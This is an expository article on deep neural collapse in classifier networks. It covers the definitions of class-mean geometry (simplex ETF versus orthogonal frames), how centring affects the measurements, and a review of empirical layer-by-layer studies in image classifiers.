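# Deep neural collapse: do class means become orthogonal in the intermediate layers of deep networks?

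## Neural collapse and what it would mean in an earlier layer

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern in neural networks trained to sort inputs into classes. Late in training, the network's internal representations of the training examples in each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes settle into a symmetric arrangement. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) gave the first full description of the pattern, but only in the last layer. Deep neural collapse is the claim that something similar happens in earlier layers. Many of the theorems address a form in which the class points in those layers lie at right angles to one another and at equal distances from the origin.

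The claim is that the features within each class shrink toward their mean and that the class means are at right angles to each other. A layer can have either property without the other, so each needs its own definition and measurement.

### Layers, features and losses

A classifier takes an input such as an image, written as a vector of numbers, and produces $K$ scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The network computes the scores in stages called layers. In each layer it multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds an adjustable vector (the bias), and passes every entry of the result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, $\sigma(x)=\max(0,x)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits this step. In the notation of Zhu, Ding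 and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, a three-layer network computes

$$W_3\,\sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3 .$$

Many of the theorems about deep neural collapse concern layers without biases, where the $b$ terms are zero.

The feature vector of an input at layer $l$ is the vector that the weight matrix $W_l$ multiplies. Last-layer features are the vectors that the final weight matrix multiplies. Feature vectors usually have far more entries than there are classes. Zhu and colleagues give 512 as the typical number for a ResNet, a common image architecture, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ten mutually perpendicular vectors need at least ten dimensions, so they fit easily in 512.

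Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores are bad. For an example of class $c$ the target is the one-hot vector $y_c$, which has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. The squared-error loss is the squared distance $\|z-y_c\|^2$ between the score vector $z$ and that target. The cross-entropy loss turns the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class:

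$$-\log\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}} .$$

Squared error is lowest when the correct class's score is 1 and every other score is 0. Cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between the scores, because adding the same number to all $K$ of them leaves the fraction unchanged. It approaches zero only as the gaps between the correct class's score and the others grow without limit. Weight decay penalises large weights by adding a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

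A matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, each by its own factor, and these factors are its singular values. The matrix's rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which is also the number of linearly independent columns.

### Four properties of the last layer

Training error, the share of training examples that the network misclassifies, can reach zero while the loss is still well above zero. The modern practice is to keep training past that point. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training, and they measured it for three network architectures across seven standard datasets.

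Write $h_{c,i}$ for the last-layer feature vector of the $i$-th training example of class $c$, with $n$ examples in every class. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of the $n$ vectors of class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average of the $K$ class means. Over the terminal phase, the trained networks approached four properties:

1. NC1: the features of a class coincide, so that $h_{c,i}=\mu_c$ for every $i$.
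2. NC2: the centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ all have the same length, and every pair of them has cosine $-1/(K-1)$.
3. NC3: row $c$ of the last weight matrix is a positive multiple of $\mu_c-\mu_G$.
4. NC4: the network assigns an input to the class whose mean is nearest to the input's feature vector.

The fourth follows from the other three. The shape in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, in which $K$ equally long vectors point as far away from one another as possible. To see why their cosine is $-1/(K-1)$, suppose $K$ vectors of length $a$ all have the same pairwise cosine $q$. The squared length of their sum is $Ka^2+K(K-1)a^2q$. This cannot be negative, so $q\ge -1/(K-1)$, with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero. Two vectors in a simplex ETF point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96.4 degrees apart. In an orthogonal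 frame, every pair is 90 degrees apart for any $K$, so with ten classes the two shapes differ by only about six degrees.

### The same properties in an earlier layer

Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, wrote down a version of the first three properties for an arbitrary layer without biases. Let $h^{(l)}_{c,i}$ be the features at layer $l$, let $\mu^{(l)}_c$ be their class means, and let $M_l$ be the matrix that has those $K$ class means as its columns. Then:

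- DNC1: $h^{(l)}_{c,i}=h^{(l)}_{c,j}$ for every class $c$ and all examples $i,j$.
- DNC2: $M_l^\top M_l=\rho I_K$ for some $\rho>0$, where $I_K$ is the $K\times K$ identity matrix.
- DNC3: every row of $W_l$ is either zero or a multiple of some class mean $\mu^{(l)}_c$.

The entries of $M_l^\top M_l$ are the inner products between class means. Under DNC2, the diagonal entries equal the squared length $\rho$ and the rest are zero, so the class means form an orthogonal frame of rank $K$. DNC3 is easiest to read one row of $W_l$ at a time. The inner product of a row with the incoming features gives one entry of the next layer's vector. If the row lies along $\mu^{(l)}_c$ and the class means are perpendicular, that entry is non-zero for class $c$ and zero for every other class. There is no DNC4, because Súkeník and colleagues regard nearest-mean classification as well defined only for networks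 with biases.

DNC1 and DNC2 can refer to the features before or after ReLU, and the choice can change whether they hold. Suppose two classes have the vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ before ReLU. These point in opposite directions, so DNC2 fails. ReLU turns them into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are orthogonal, and raises the rank from one to two. DNC1 is less sensitive to the choice, but it can also fail before ReLU and hold after it. For example, if two features of the same class are $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$, ReLU maps both to $(1,0)$.

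Why right angles here, when NC2 has a simplex ETF? Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, give the absence of biases as the reason. The clearest justification is a pair of theorems by Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*. They studied a simplified problem that keeps only the last weight matrix $W$ and treats the features entering it as free variables, the idea that the deep unconstrained features model later extends to several layers. The quantity to minimise is squared error plus a penalty of strength $\lambda_W$ on the squared weights and one of strength $\lambda_H$ on the squared features. Suppose the features have at least $K$ entries and $s=K\sqrt{n\lambda_H\lambda_W}$ is below 1. Without a bias, every global minimum has coinciding features within each class, orthogonal class means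 of equal length, and weight rows proportional to those means. The scores for class $c$ come out as $(1-s)\,y_c$, the one-hot target slightly shrunk by the penalties. With a bias that carries no penalty, every global minimum instead has class means that sum to zero and form a simplex ETF, and each entry of the bias equals $1/K$. (If $s$ exceeds 1, the penalties outweigh the fit and the best weights and features are all zero.)

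The difference comes from the targets, which are $K$ mutually perpendicular one-hot vectors. Without a bias, the product of weights and features has to reproduce these vectors on its own, and the penalty is smallest when the class means are perpendicular to one another and so are the weight vectors. An unpenalized bias can supply the part that all the targets share, which is $1/K$ in every position. The product then only has to reproduce $y_c$ minus that shared part. These $K$ differences sum to zero, so they span only $K-1$ dimensions, and they form a simplex ETF. When the bias is moderately penalized, the optimum may be neither orthogonal nor a simplex ETF, although in Tirer and Bruna's experiments the means still formed a simplex ETF after centring.

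This argument depends on squared error. For cross-entropy with penalised or bounded weights and features, earlier theorems on the same kind of model give a simplex ETF with or without a bias. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, so a component common to all the scores increases the penalty without reducing the loss. Leaving out biases is therefore not enough to make the class means orthogonal.

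ReLU gives a separate reason to expect orthogonal class means. Its outputs have no negative entries, so the inner product of two such vectors cannot be negative, and the angle between them cannot exceed 90 degrees. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) analysed two-layer ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay, on data where inputs of the same class have positive inner products and inputs of different classes have negative ones. They found that, under further conditions on the starting weights, training leads to orthogonal class means. Within-class collapse is weaker, since the features of a class end up sharing a direction but not necessarily a length.

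Non-negative features allow the class means to be orthogonal but don't require it, as Zhu and colleagues show with a short calculation. If the features form a simplex ETF, adding one fixed vector $\alpha$ to all of them can make every entry non-negative. Changing the bias by $-W\alpha$ then keeps every score, and therefore the cross-entropy loss, the same. So in a layer with a bias, the loss alone does not determine the global mean, which determines whether the class means are orthogonal.

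### What centring removes

With three classes the relation between the two shapes fits on a page. Take the class means to be the unit axis vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which form an orthogonal frame. Their global mean is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and subtracting it gives

$$\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right).$$

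Each of these has squared length $\tfrac49+\tfrac19+\tfrac19=\tfrac23$, and each pair has inner product $-\tfrac29-\tfrac29+\tfrac19=-\tfrac13$. The cosine is therefore $-\tfrac13\big/\tfrac23=-\tfrac12$, which equals $-1/(K-1)$ for $K=3$, so centring has turned the orthogonal frame into a simplex ETF. Tirer and Bruna give the general version for every $K$. If $M^\top M=\rho I_K$, the inner products of the centred means form the matrix $\rho\,(I_K-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector. This is the inner-product matrix of a simplex ETF.

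The converse fails. Suppose the centred means $v_1,\dots,v_K$ form a simplex ETF of length $a$, and write each original mean as $\mu_c=\mu_G+v_c$. If the global mean is at right angles to all the $v_c$, then for two different classes $c$ and $d$

$$\mu_c\cdot\mu_d=\|\mu_G\|^2-\frac{a^2}{K-1}.$$

This is zero only when $\|\mu_G\|^2=a^2/(K-1)$. If the global mean has any other length, the class means are not orthogonal, even though their centred versions form a perfect simplex ETF. If the global mean is not orthogonal to the $v_c$, DNC2 also fails, because the uncentred class means then have unequal lengths.

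A camera tripod has the same geometry. Seen from directly above, its three legs are always 120 degrees apart, however high the head stands, but they are perpendicular to each other at only one height. The table below adds $(t,t,t)$ to each of the three centred vectors from the example, for three values of $t$.

| $t$ | Mean of class 1 | $\lVert\mu_G\rVert^2$ | Angle between centred means | Angle between original means | Singular values of $M$ |
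|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ | 0 | 120° | 120° | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1/3 | $(1,0,0)$ | 1/3 | 120° | 90° | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | $(\tfrac53,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ | 3 | 120° | about 43° | 3, 1, 1 |

Here $a^2/(K-1)=\tfrac13$, so only the middle row is an orthogonal frame. The means in the bottom row have only positive entries, so a ReLU layer could produce them.

Checking whether the centred means form a simplex ETF can therefore rule out an orthogonal frame for the original means, but cannot confirm one. This matters for reading the literature because the same name is used for both conditions. *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) applied the centred test to hidden layers. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026), which works with cross-entropy, likewise uses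 "deep neural collapse" for centred class means that form a simplex ETF. A layer can be collapsed in this sense without its original means forming the orthogonal frame that DNC2 requires.

The centred test is uninformative when there are only two classes. Subtracting the midpoint from two distinct class means always gives two opposite vectors of equal length, which form the simplex ETF for $K=2$.

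### Measuring the three properties

Trained networks approach these properties without reaching them exactly, so experiments report distances from the ideal. For DNC1 the common measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ at a layer are

$$\Sigma_W=\frac1{Kn}\sum_{c,i}(h_{c,i}-\mu_c)(h_{c,i}-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\frac1K\sum_c(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

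The trace of a matrix, written $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of its diagonal entries. $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)$ is the average squared distance from an example to its class mean, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$ is the average squared distance from a class mean to the global mean. The trace ratio $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$ measures DNC1 and is zero when DNC1 holds.

In a made-up example, a layer has two-dimensional features and two classes with two examples each. Class A has features $(4,0)$ and $(4,2)$, with mean $(4,1)$. Class B has features $(0,4)$ and $(2,4)$, with mean $(1,4)$. Every example is at distance 1 from its class mean, so $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)=1$. The global mean is $(2.5,2.5)$. Each class mean differs from it by 1.5 in both coordinates, so $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)=1.5^2+1.5^2=4.5$. The trace ratio is $1/4.5$, about 0.22.

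Other measures of the same property give different values for the same layer. Zhu and colleagues use $\tfrac1K\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)$, where the dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not invertible. This measure counts spread only along directions in which the class means differ. In the invented layer, half of the spread lies along the line joining the two means, so the measure is about 0.06. Rangamani and colleagues divide the within-class trace by the total, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$, and count a layer as collapsed when the result is below roughly 0.2. For the invented layer the result is $1/5.5$, about 0.18, so it would count as collapsed even though the examples in each class are not at a single point. Rangamani and colleagues point out that their threshold is a much weaker requirement than the limit of zero in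 NC1.

For DNC2 the measure is the condition number of the class-mean matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, $\kappa(M)=s_1/s_K$. It equals 1 exactly when all $K$ singular values are equal and non-zero, which is the same as $M^\top M=\rho I_K$. In the invented layer

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by a factor of 5 and the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)$ by a factor of 3, so $\kappa(M)=5/3$, about 1.67. The angle between the two class means is about 62 degrees.

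If the examples of each class shrink onto their mean while the means stay fixed, the trace ratio falls to zero but the condition number is still 1.67, so DNC1 holds without DNC2. DNC2 can also hold without DNC1. With $(3,0)$ and $(5,0)$ in class A and $(0,3)$ and $(0,5)$ in class B, the means are $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The condition number is then exactly 1, but the trace ratio is $1/8$.

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) defines the condition number with the smallest *non-zero* singular value. Under that definition, the simplex ETF in the top row of the table above, with singular values 1, 1 and 0, has a condition number of 1. So does any other arrangement of lower rank whose non-zero singular values are equal. Under the stricter definition, which includes zero singular values, the condition number is infinite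 in all these cases. The choice of definition doesn't affect the paper's theorem, because the network nearly reproduces all $K$ one-hot labels by applying a single matrix to the features in question, which is impossible unless their class means have rank $K$. In other settings, a condition number of 1 under the paper's definition establishes an orthogonal frame only if the class means also have rank $K$.

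DNC3 concerns the angle between the rows of a weight matrix and the class means. Súkeník and colleagues take the sine of the angle between each row of $W_l$ and the closest class mean, then average these sines, weighting each by the length of its row so that rows near zero hardly count. The ideal value is 0. In the invented layer, a row $(1,0)$ would be 14 degrees from the mean $(4,1)$ and have a sine of about 0.24. At the last layer, where each row belongs to a known class, Jacot and colleagues average the cosine between each example's features and the row for its class, and the ideal value is 1.

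Rangamani and colleagues use a looser criterion in hidden layers. They compare the subspace spanned by the centred class means with the subspace of the weight matrix's strongest input directions, and they also require the leading singular values to be equal. Rows that each point halfway between two class means can meet this criterion because they lie in the right subspace, but they violate DNC3. Even the row-by-row angle stops being meaningful when the class means are far from perpendicular. Súkeník and colleagues did not measure DNC3 in their 2024 experiments because they consider it ill-defined for solutions without DNC2.

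## Measurements in trained image classifiers

Several groups have measured DNC1 and DNC2, or similar properties, layer by layer in ordinary image classifiers. Their evidence is much stronger for DNC1 than for DNC2. In the deeper hidden layers, the features of each class cluster around their mean, in many networks well before the last layer. The class means also become more evenly arranged with depth, but nearly all the angle measurements use centred means, so they cannot confirm that the class means form an orthogonal frame.

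The experiments use the same few datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Like CIFAR-10, these three have ten classes each. Most of the networks have one of three designs. In a multilayer perceptron, every entry of a layer's output depends on every entry of its input. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A ResNet is a convolutional network that adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output.

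### Eigenvalues of the class means

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, trained eight-layer perceptrons with 2,048 units in each hidden layer on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy. At each layer Papyan computed the average of $hh^\top$ over all training examples and examined its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue gives the average squared size of the features along one direction. The matrix splits exactly into a part that comes from the class means and a part that comes from the spread around them:

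$$\frac1{Kn}\sum_{c,i}h_{c,i}h_{c,i}^\top=\frac1K\sum_c\mu_c\mu_c^\top+\Sigma_W .$$

The class-mean part has at most $K$ non-zero eigenvalues, given by $s_k^2/K$, where $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are the singular values of the class-mean matrix $M$. DNC2 therefore holds exactly when all $K$ eigenvalues are equal and non-zero.

In the early layers, the class means are too weak to show up in the eigenvalues of the whole matrix. In deeper layers, $K$ eigenvalues separate from the rest, and the gap widens with depth. To find the cause of these $K$ eigenvalues, Papyan removed the directions that the class means span and recomputed the eigenvalues. The $K$ large eigenvalues disappeared, and the others barely changed.

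Papyan then compared the eigenvalues of the class-mean part with one another, leaving out the largest, which comes from the global mean. The ratio of the second largest to the smallest fell with depth, until the two were of similar size. Papyan concluded that the class means come closer to orthogonal in deeper layers once the global mean is subtracted. Strictly, centred means cannot all be orthogonal, and equal eigenvalues make them a simplex ETF.

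That largest eigenvalue decides whether the original means are orthogonal. Suppose that the centred means form a simplex ETF, that the global mean is at right angles to them, and that the eigenvalue belonging to the global mean is $r$ times each of the others. Then any two of the original class means have cosine

$$\frac{r-1}{r+K-1},$$

which is zero only for $r=1$. With ten classes, $r=2$ gives an angle of about 85 degrees and $r=10$ gives about 62. The bottom row of the three-class table in the previous section has $r=9$. Its means are only 43 degrees apart, although the ratio of its second-largest eigenvalue to its smallest is a perfect 1.

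In Papyan's plots, the top eigenvalue is isolated from the others in some layers. By the formula above, the uncentred class means in those layers were less than 90 degrees apart, which is evidence against DNC2. The study is better evidence for a simplex ETF after centring than for near-orthogonal class means in hidden layers, though it is often cited as an early observation of near-orthogonality.

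### Collapse during training, and on new images

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) used the trace ratio to track within-class spread at each hidden layer during training. They trained a perceptron with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 per class, using cross-entropy for 80,000 steps. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the middle one later and less, and the first one least.

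Hui and colleagues named the pattern cascading collapse. They tentatively suggested that late in training, once the last layer has collapsed and barely changes, it might drive the features one layer down towards collapse, and so on backwards through the network. They call the experiment preliminary, and it used only one small network. The curves don't show whether the earlier layers would eventually reach zero spread or level off above it. Hui and colleagues measured no angles, so the result is evidence only about DNC1.

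DNC1 describes training examples. Hui and colleagues also asked whether it extends to new images, and they distinguished a strong and a weak form of this collapse. In the strong form, the features of each new image map to the point for its correct class. In the weak form, they map to any one of $K$ points, possibly the wrong one. The strong form appears almost impossible to satisfy, because Hui and colleagues require it for training sets of every size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to classify all new images as well as any classifier could.

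They measured the last layer of three types of convolutional network (ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks) on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. The spread of the test features did not become negligible in any combination of network and dataset, and it stayed far above that of the training features. They also tested the weak form for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using a clustering algorithm to choose the $K$ points, and it failed too. Even the training features kept a noticeable spread in some runs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10.

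When Hui and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread of the test features fell while that of the training features rose. The rise may only reflect when they stopped training, since they expect the training spread to reach zero for every set size if training continued forever. Still, they conclude that neural collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon, with no clear link to performance on new data.

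Hui and colleagues also argue that collapse can be harmful. Suppose a network learns to separate CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes each, and its features collapse to two points on all images. A classifier that uses only those features can output at most two different labels, so it can assign at most 20% of the images to the correct one of the original ten classes. Real networks do not collapse this far on new images. In their experiments, Hui and colleagues trained a perceptron to tell odd digits from even ones and a ResNet to tell animals from vehicles, saved copies during training, and retrained each copy on the individual classes. The copies with more collapse on the original training set still reached lower accuracy on the new task.

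### A constant factor per layer

The decline in spread from one layer to the next often follows a simple rule, which researchers call the law of equi-separation. Let $D_l$ be the pseudo-inverse measure of within-class spread after layer $l$. In a trained network each layer multiplies this measure by roughly the same factor $\rho<1$, so that

$$D_l\approx\rho^{\,l}D_0 .$$

The rule emerges during training. It holds approximately for ReLU perceptrons of 4, 8 and 20 layers trained on FashionMNIST with three common algorithms. It also holds approximately for a range of other architectures and datasets.

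With $\rho=\tfrac12$, eight layers reduce the measure to 1/256 of its starting value, and the first two account for about three quarters of the fall. The measure shrinks at every layer but never reaches zero, so DNC1 becomes a better approximation with depth, and no particular layer marks the start of collapse. Any boundary between collapsed and uncollapsed layers depends on the cut-off the experimenter picks. The rule allows any angle between the class means, because the measure concerns only the spread within classes relative to those means.

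### Layers beyond the 0.2 threshold

Rangamani and colleagues chose such a cut-off and then measured a whole set of properties on either side of it. They trained three designs on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN:

- a perceptron with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units;
- a convolutional network with 20 layers of 128 channels, after an initial stage that shrinks the image;
- a ResNet with 18 layers for MNIST and FashionMNIST, 34 for SVHN and 50 for CIFAR-10.

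All the networks were trained for 350 passes through the data with squared error and weight decay, typically of strength 0.0005. The perceptron and the convolutional network use batch normalisation. For each entry of a layer's output, this subtracts the entry's average over the current batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

In the networks presented as collapsing, the within-class share of the total variance drops below the 0.2 threshold at some hidden layer and stays below it in all later layers. At a share of 0.2, the typical distance from an example to its class mean is still half the typical distance from a class mean to the global mean.

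**Angles.** Rangamani and colleagues report three statistics for the centred class means. One is the average, over pairs of classes, of the cosine plus $1/(K-1)$. This is zero for a simplex ETF, but a value near zero is weak evidence for one, because centred means sum to zero. If they also have equal lengths, their cosines average $-1/(K-1)$ whatever the individual angles are. For example, four class means at the corners of a square have cosines of 0 for neighbours and $-1$ for opposite corners. These average $-\tfrac13$, the same as for the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which is the simplex ETF for $K=4$.

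The other two statistics, the variation in cosines across pairs of class means and the variation in the means' lengths, are more informative. Both fell during training in the collapsed layers, most clearly in those nearest the output. Some variation remained in the earlier collapsed layers, especially in the convolutional networks. The features of each class therefore cluster around their mean a few layers before the means form a regular arrangement.

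**Weights.** Rangamani and colleagues compared two subspaces at each layer, one spanned by the centred class means and the other by the weights' strongest input directions. Two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a strong overlap is unlikely to arise by chance. The overlap was small at the start of training and much larger by the end, when it was largest in the collapsed layers. In the ResNets it was strongest just before a block's input is added to its output, and weaker inside the blocks.

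A calculation by Papyan gives a reason to expect this overlap when training includes weight decay. Let $\delta_{c,i}$ be the derivative of the loss on one training example with respect to the vector that layer $l$ produces before ReLU. Once training has settled, the pull of the loss on $W_l$ exactly balances the pull of weight decay, whose strength is $\eta$. Solving for the weights gives

$$W_l=-\frac1\eta\cdot\frac1{Kn}\sum_{c,i}\delta_{c,i}\,h_{c,i}^\top .$$

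Every row of $W_l$ is therefore a weighted sum of the feature vectors that enter the layer. If those features have collapsed, every row is a weighted sum of the $K$ class means. This explains why the subspaces overlap, but it does not establish DNC3.

The formula also implies that $W_l$ has rank at most $K$ once its input features have collapsed, and the measurements fit this. Papyan found that $K$ singular values of the weight matrices stood out above the rest in the perceptron's deeper layers, and traced them to the class means. Rangamani and colleagues found the same in the collapsed layers of their perceptrons and ResNets, where the top $K$ singular values were also nearly equal. The effect was less clear in their convolutional networks.

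Equal singular values are little evidence that class means are orthogonal, because a matrix that stretches $K$ directions by the same factor preserves the angles between any vectors in the span of those directions. Class means in that span that are 60 degrees apart stay 60 degrees apart after the multiplication, and only batch normalisation and ReLU can then change the angle.

Rangamani and colleagues also classified each image by the nearest class mean, using the features of one hidden layer at a time. This was less accurate than the full network in the lower layers, but as accurate in the collapsed layers. The first collapsed layer therefore already contained the information needed for the final answer in a very simple form.

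Rangamani and colleagues tracked the stable rank of the features around their class means, which measures how many directions carry much of the spread. It rose through the lower layers and then fell in the collapsed ones. They suggest the network first moves the images into a high-dimensional space, where the classes are easier to separate, and then discards information that does not help to classify them.

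### Replacing the collapsed layers

If the lower layers already determine the predicted class, the collapsed layers should not need training. Rangamani and colleagues tested this with ten-layer perceptrons on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They fixed each upper layer's weight matrix to a simplex ETF and trained only the lower layers. Fixing layers 7 to 10, the collapsed ones, did not reduce accuracy, but fixing layers further down did. They conclude that the features learned in the bottom half of the network matter most.

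The choice of fixed matrix affects what one can infer from this. The last layer gets a simplex ETF with one vector per class. The hidden layers below it get one with as many vectors as the layer has units, $H=1024$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{H-1}}\left(I_H-\frac1H\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right).$$

This matrix subtracts the average of a vector's entries from every entry and multiplies the result by about 1.0005. Apart from that common shift, it leaves the vector almost unchanged, so fixing a hidden layer's weights to this matrix is close to deleting them. The matrix has rank 1,023, whereas the trained weights in the collapsed layers had only about ten large singular values. The experiment is good evidence that the network can do without trained weights in its upper layers, but it is not evidence that training gives those weights the form of a simplex ETF or makes the class means orthogonal. The lower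 layers also train with the fixed layers already in place and can adapt to them.

Hidden layers do not always collapse. While looking for training settings that produced the clearest collapse, Rangamani and colleagues found convolutional networks that did not collapse, and they describe two, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on FashionMNIST. After 600 passes through the data, the within-class variance of both remained high in every layer before the last. The centred means did not form a simplex ETF, and classifying inputs by the nearest class mean in a hidden layer did not reproduce the network's predictions. They do not identify the conditions that separate these runs from those that collapsed. Because they searched for settings that favoured collapse, their main results show that it can happen in many designs and datasets, but not how often it happens in ordinary practice.

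### Early clustering, later separation

In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023), Parker, Onal and colleagues ran a similar survey with different settings. They trained a six-layer perceptron with 4,096 units per hidden layer, the convolutional network VGG11 and an 18-layer ResNet. They used the four datasets above and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They also used squared error, but their weight decay was 0.00001, one-fiftieth of Rangamani and colleagues' typical setting. They set no threshold and compared the size of each measure across layers.

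Almost all of the reduction in within-class spread took place in the shallower layers, where the spread fell steadily from layer to layer before levelling off in the deeper layers. This is compatible with the cascade that Hui and colleagues saw, where the first hidden layer collapsed least. Each layer builds on the output of the layers below it, so the first layer's features are the most spread out, while the next few layers can still reduce the spread the most. The two findings also describe different things, since Hui and colleagues reported the order of events during training, and Parker and colleagues mainly reported the profile across layers at the end of training.

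The levelling-off may conflict with the law of equi-separation, but only if the factor per layer moves towards 1 in the deeper layers, which would appear as a bend on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, a constant factor also produces a steep fall and then an apparent plateau, as in the example with $\rho=\tfrac12$.

Parker and colleagues averaged the absolute difference between the cosine of each pair of class means and $-1/(K-1)$. Absolute differences cannot cancel, so this average would not be zero for the square of four class means above. In their networks the average kept falling all the way to the deepest layers, so the class means were still moving towards a simplex ETF after the within-class spread had stopped improving. The lengths of the class means also became more equal with depth, though less consistently. Rangamani and colleagues also found the most regular arrangement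 nearest the output. In both studies, which used quite different weight decay, the classes clustered early in the network and their means became regularly spaced late.

The difficulty of the dataset affects how many layers the network needs to separate the classes. Parker and colleagues measured how often the class with the nearest mean at a given layer differed from the network's final prediction. This disagreement reached zero in relatively shallow layers for MNIST and SVHN, but only in the last layers for CIFAR-100. In most runs it levelled off later than the within-class spread, which makes sense because the nearest mean also becomes more reliable as the means move apart. These figures come from training images, so they show only where the network separates those images. Parker and colleagues leave the same question for new images to later work.

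CIFAR-100 was also the only dataset on which training did not significantly decrease the within-class spread of the hidden layers, though the measurements were noisy. The networks still classified the training images, and the nearest-mean rule eventually gave the same classifications. A network can therefore separate its training classes without much collapse below the last layers. Because no other dataset had more than ten classes, it is unclear from these experiments whether the number of classes or the difficulty of the images was responsible.

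Parker and colleagues repeated the experiments, replacing ReLU with either tanh, which maps every number into the range from $-1$ to 1, or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The results were largely the same. Both functions can output negative numbers, so the regular spacing of the centred means does not depend on features being non-negative.

### What the angle measurements leave open

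The table lists what each study measured in hidden layers. None of them reports the condition number of the uncentred class means, the quantity that would test DNC2.

| Study | Networks | Loss | Spread within classes | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papyan | Eight-layer perceptron | Cross-entropy | Eigenvalues, compared with those of the class means | Eigenvalues of uncentred means, with the largest set aside |
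| Hui and colleagues | Perceptron with three hidden layers | Cross-entropy | Trace ratio | Not measured |
| Rangamani and colleagues | Perceptron, convolutional network, ResNets | Squared error | Share of total variance | Lengths and angles after centring |
| Parker and colleagues | Perceptron, VGG11, ResNet | Squared error | Pseudo-inverse measure | Lengths and angles after centring |

In ReLU networks, the results for centred class means limit how the uncentred means can be arranged. If a layer's centred means form a simplex ETF and the global mean is orthogonal to them, non-negative features allow the global mean to be longer than it would be in an orthogonal frame, but not shorter. The angles between class means are therefore largest when the means form an orthogonal frame. Tanh and leaky ReLU allow negative features, so this limit does not apply and the uncentred means could themselves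 form a simplex ETF.

There is little reason to assume that the class means in the networks of Rangamani and colleagues are orthogonal. Batch normalisation replaces the average of each entry before ReLU with a learned shift, which acts as a bias and lets training adjust the global mean separately from the differences between classes. The theorems that predict an orthogonal frame mostly concern layers without such a bias. Testing them requires a network of the kind they cover and a calculation that includes the global mean. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli did both in 2024 and found trained heads whose class means had too low a rank to be orthogonal.

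### Networks that predict numbers

Compression in hidden layers also occurs in networks that have no classes. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained eight-layer perceptrons and ResNets to predict quantities such as a robot's next movements or the age of a person in a photograph. In several layers below the last, nearly all the variance of the features lay in as many directions as there were target numbers, and the weights lined up with those directions. When four targets were repeated measurements of the same running time, the features kept only one main direction. ResNets trained on driving images with too little weight decay did not collapse but still predicted well.

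## Two nonlinear layers, and any number of linear layers

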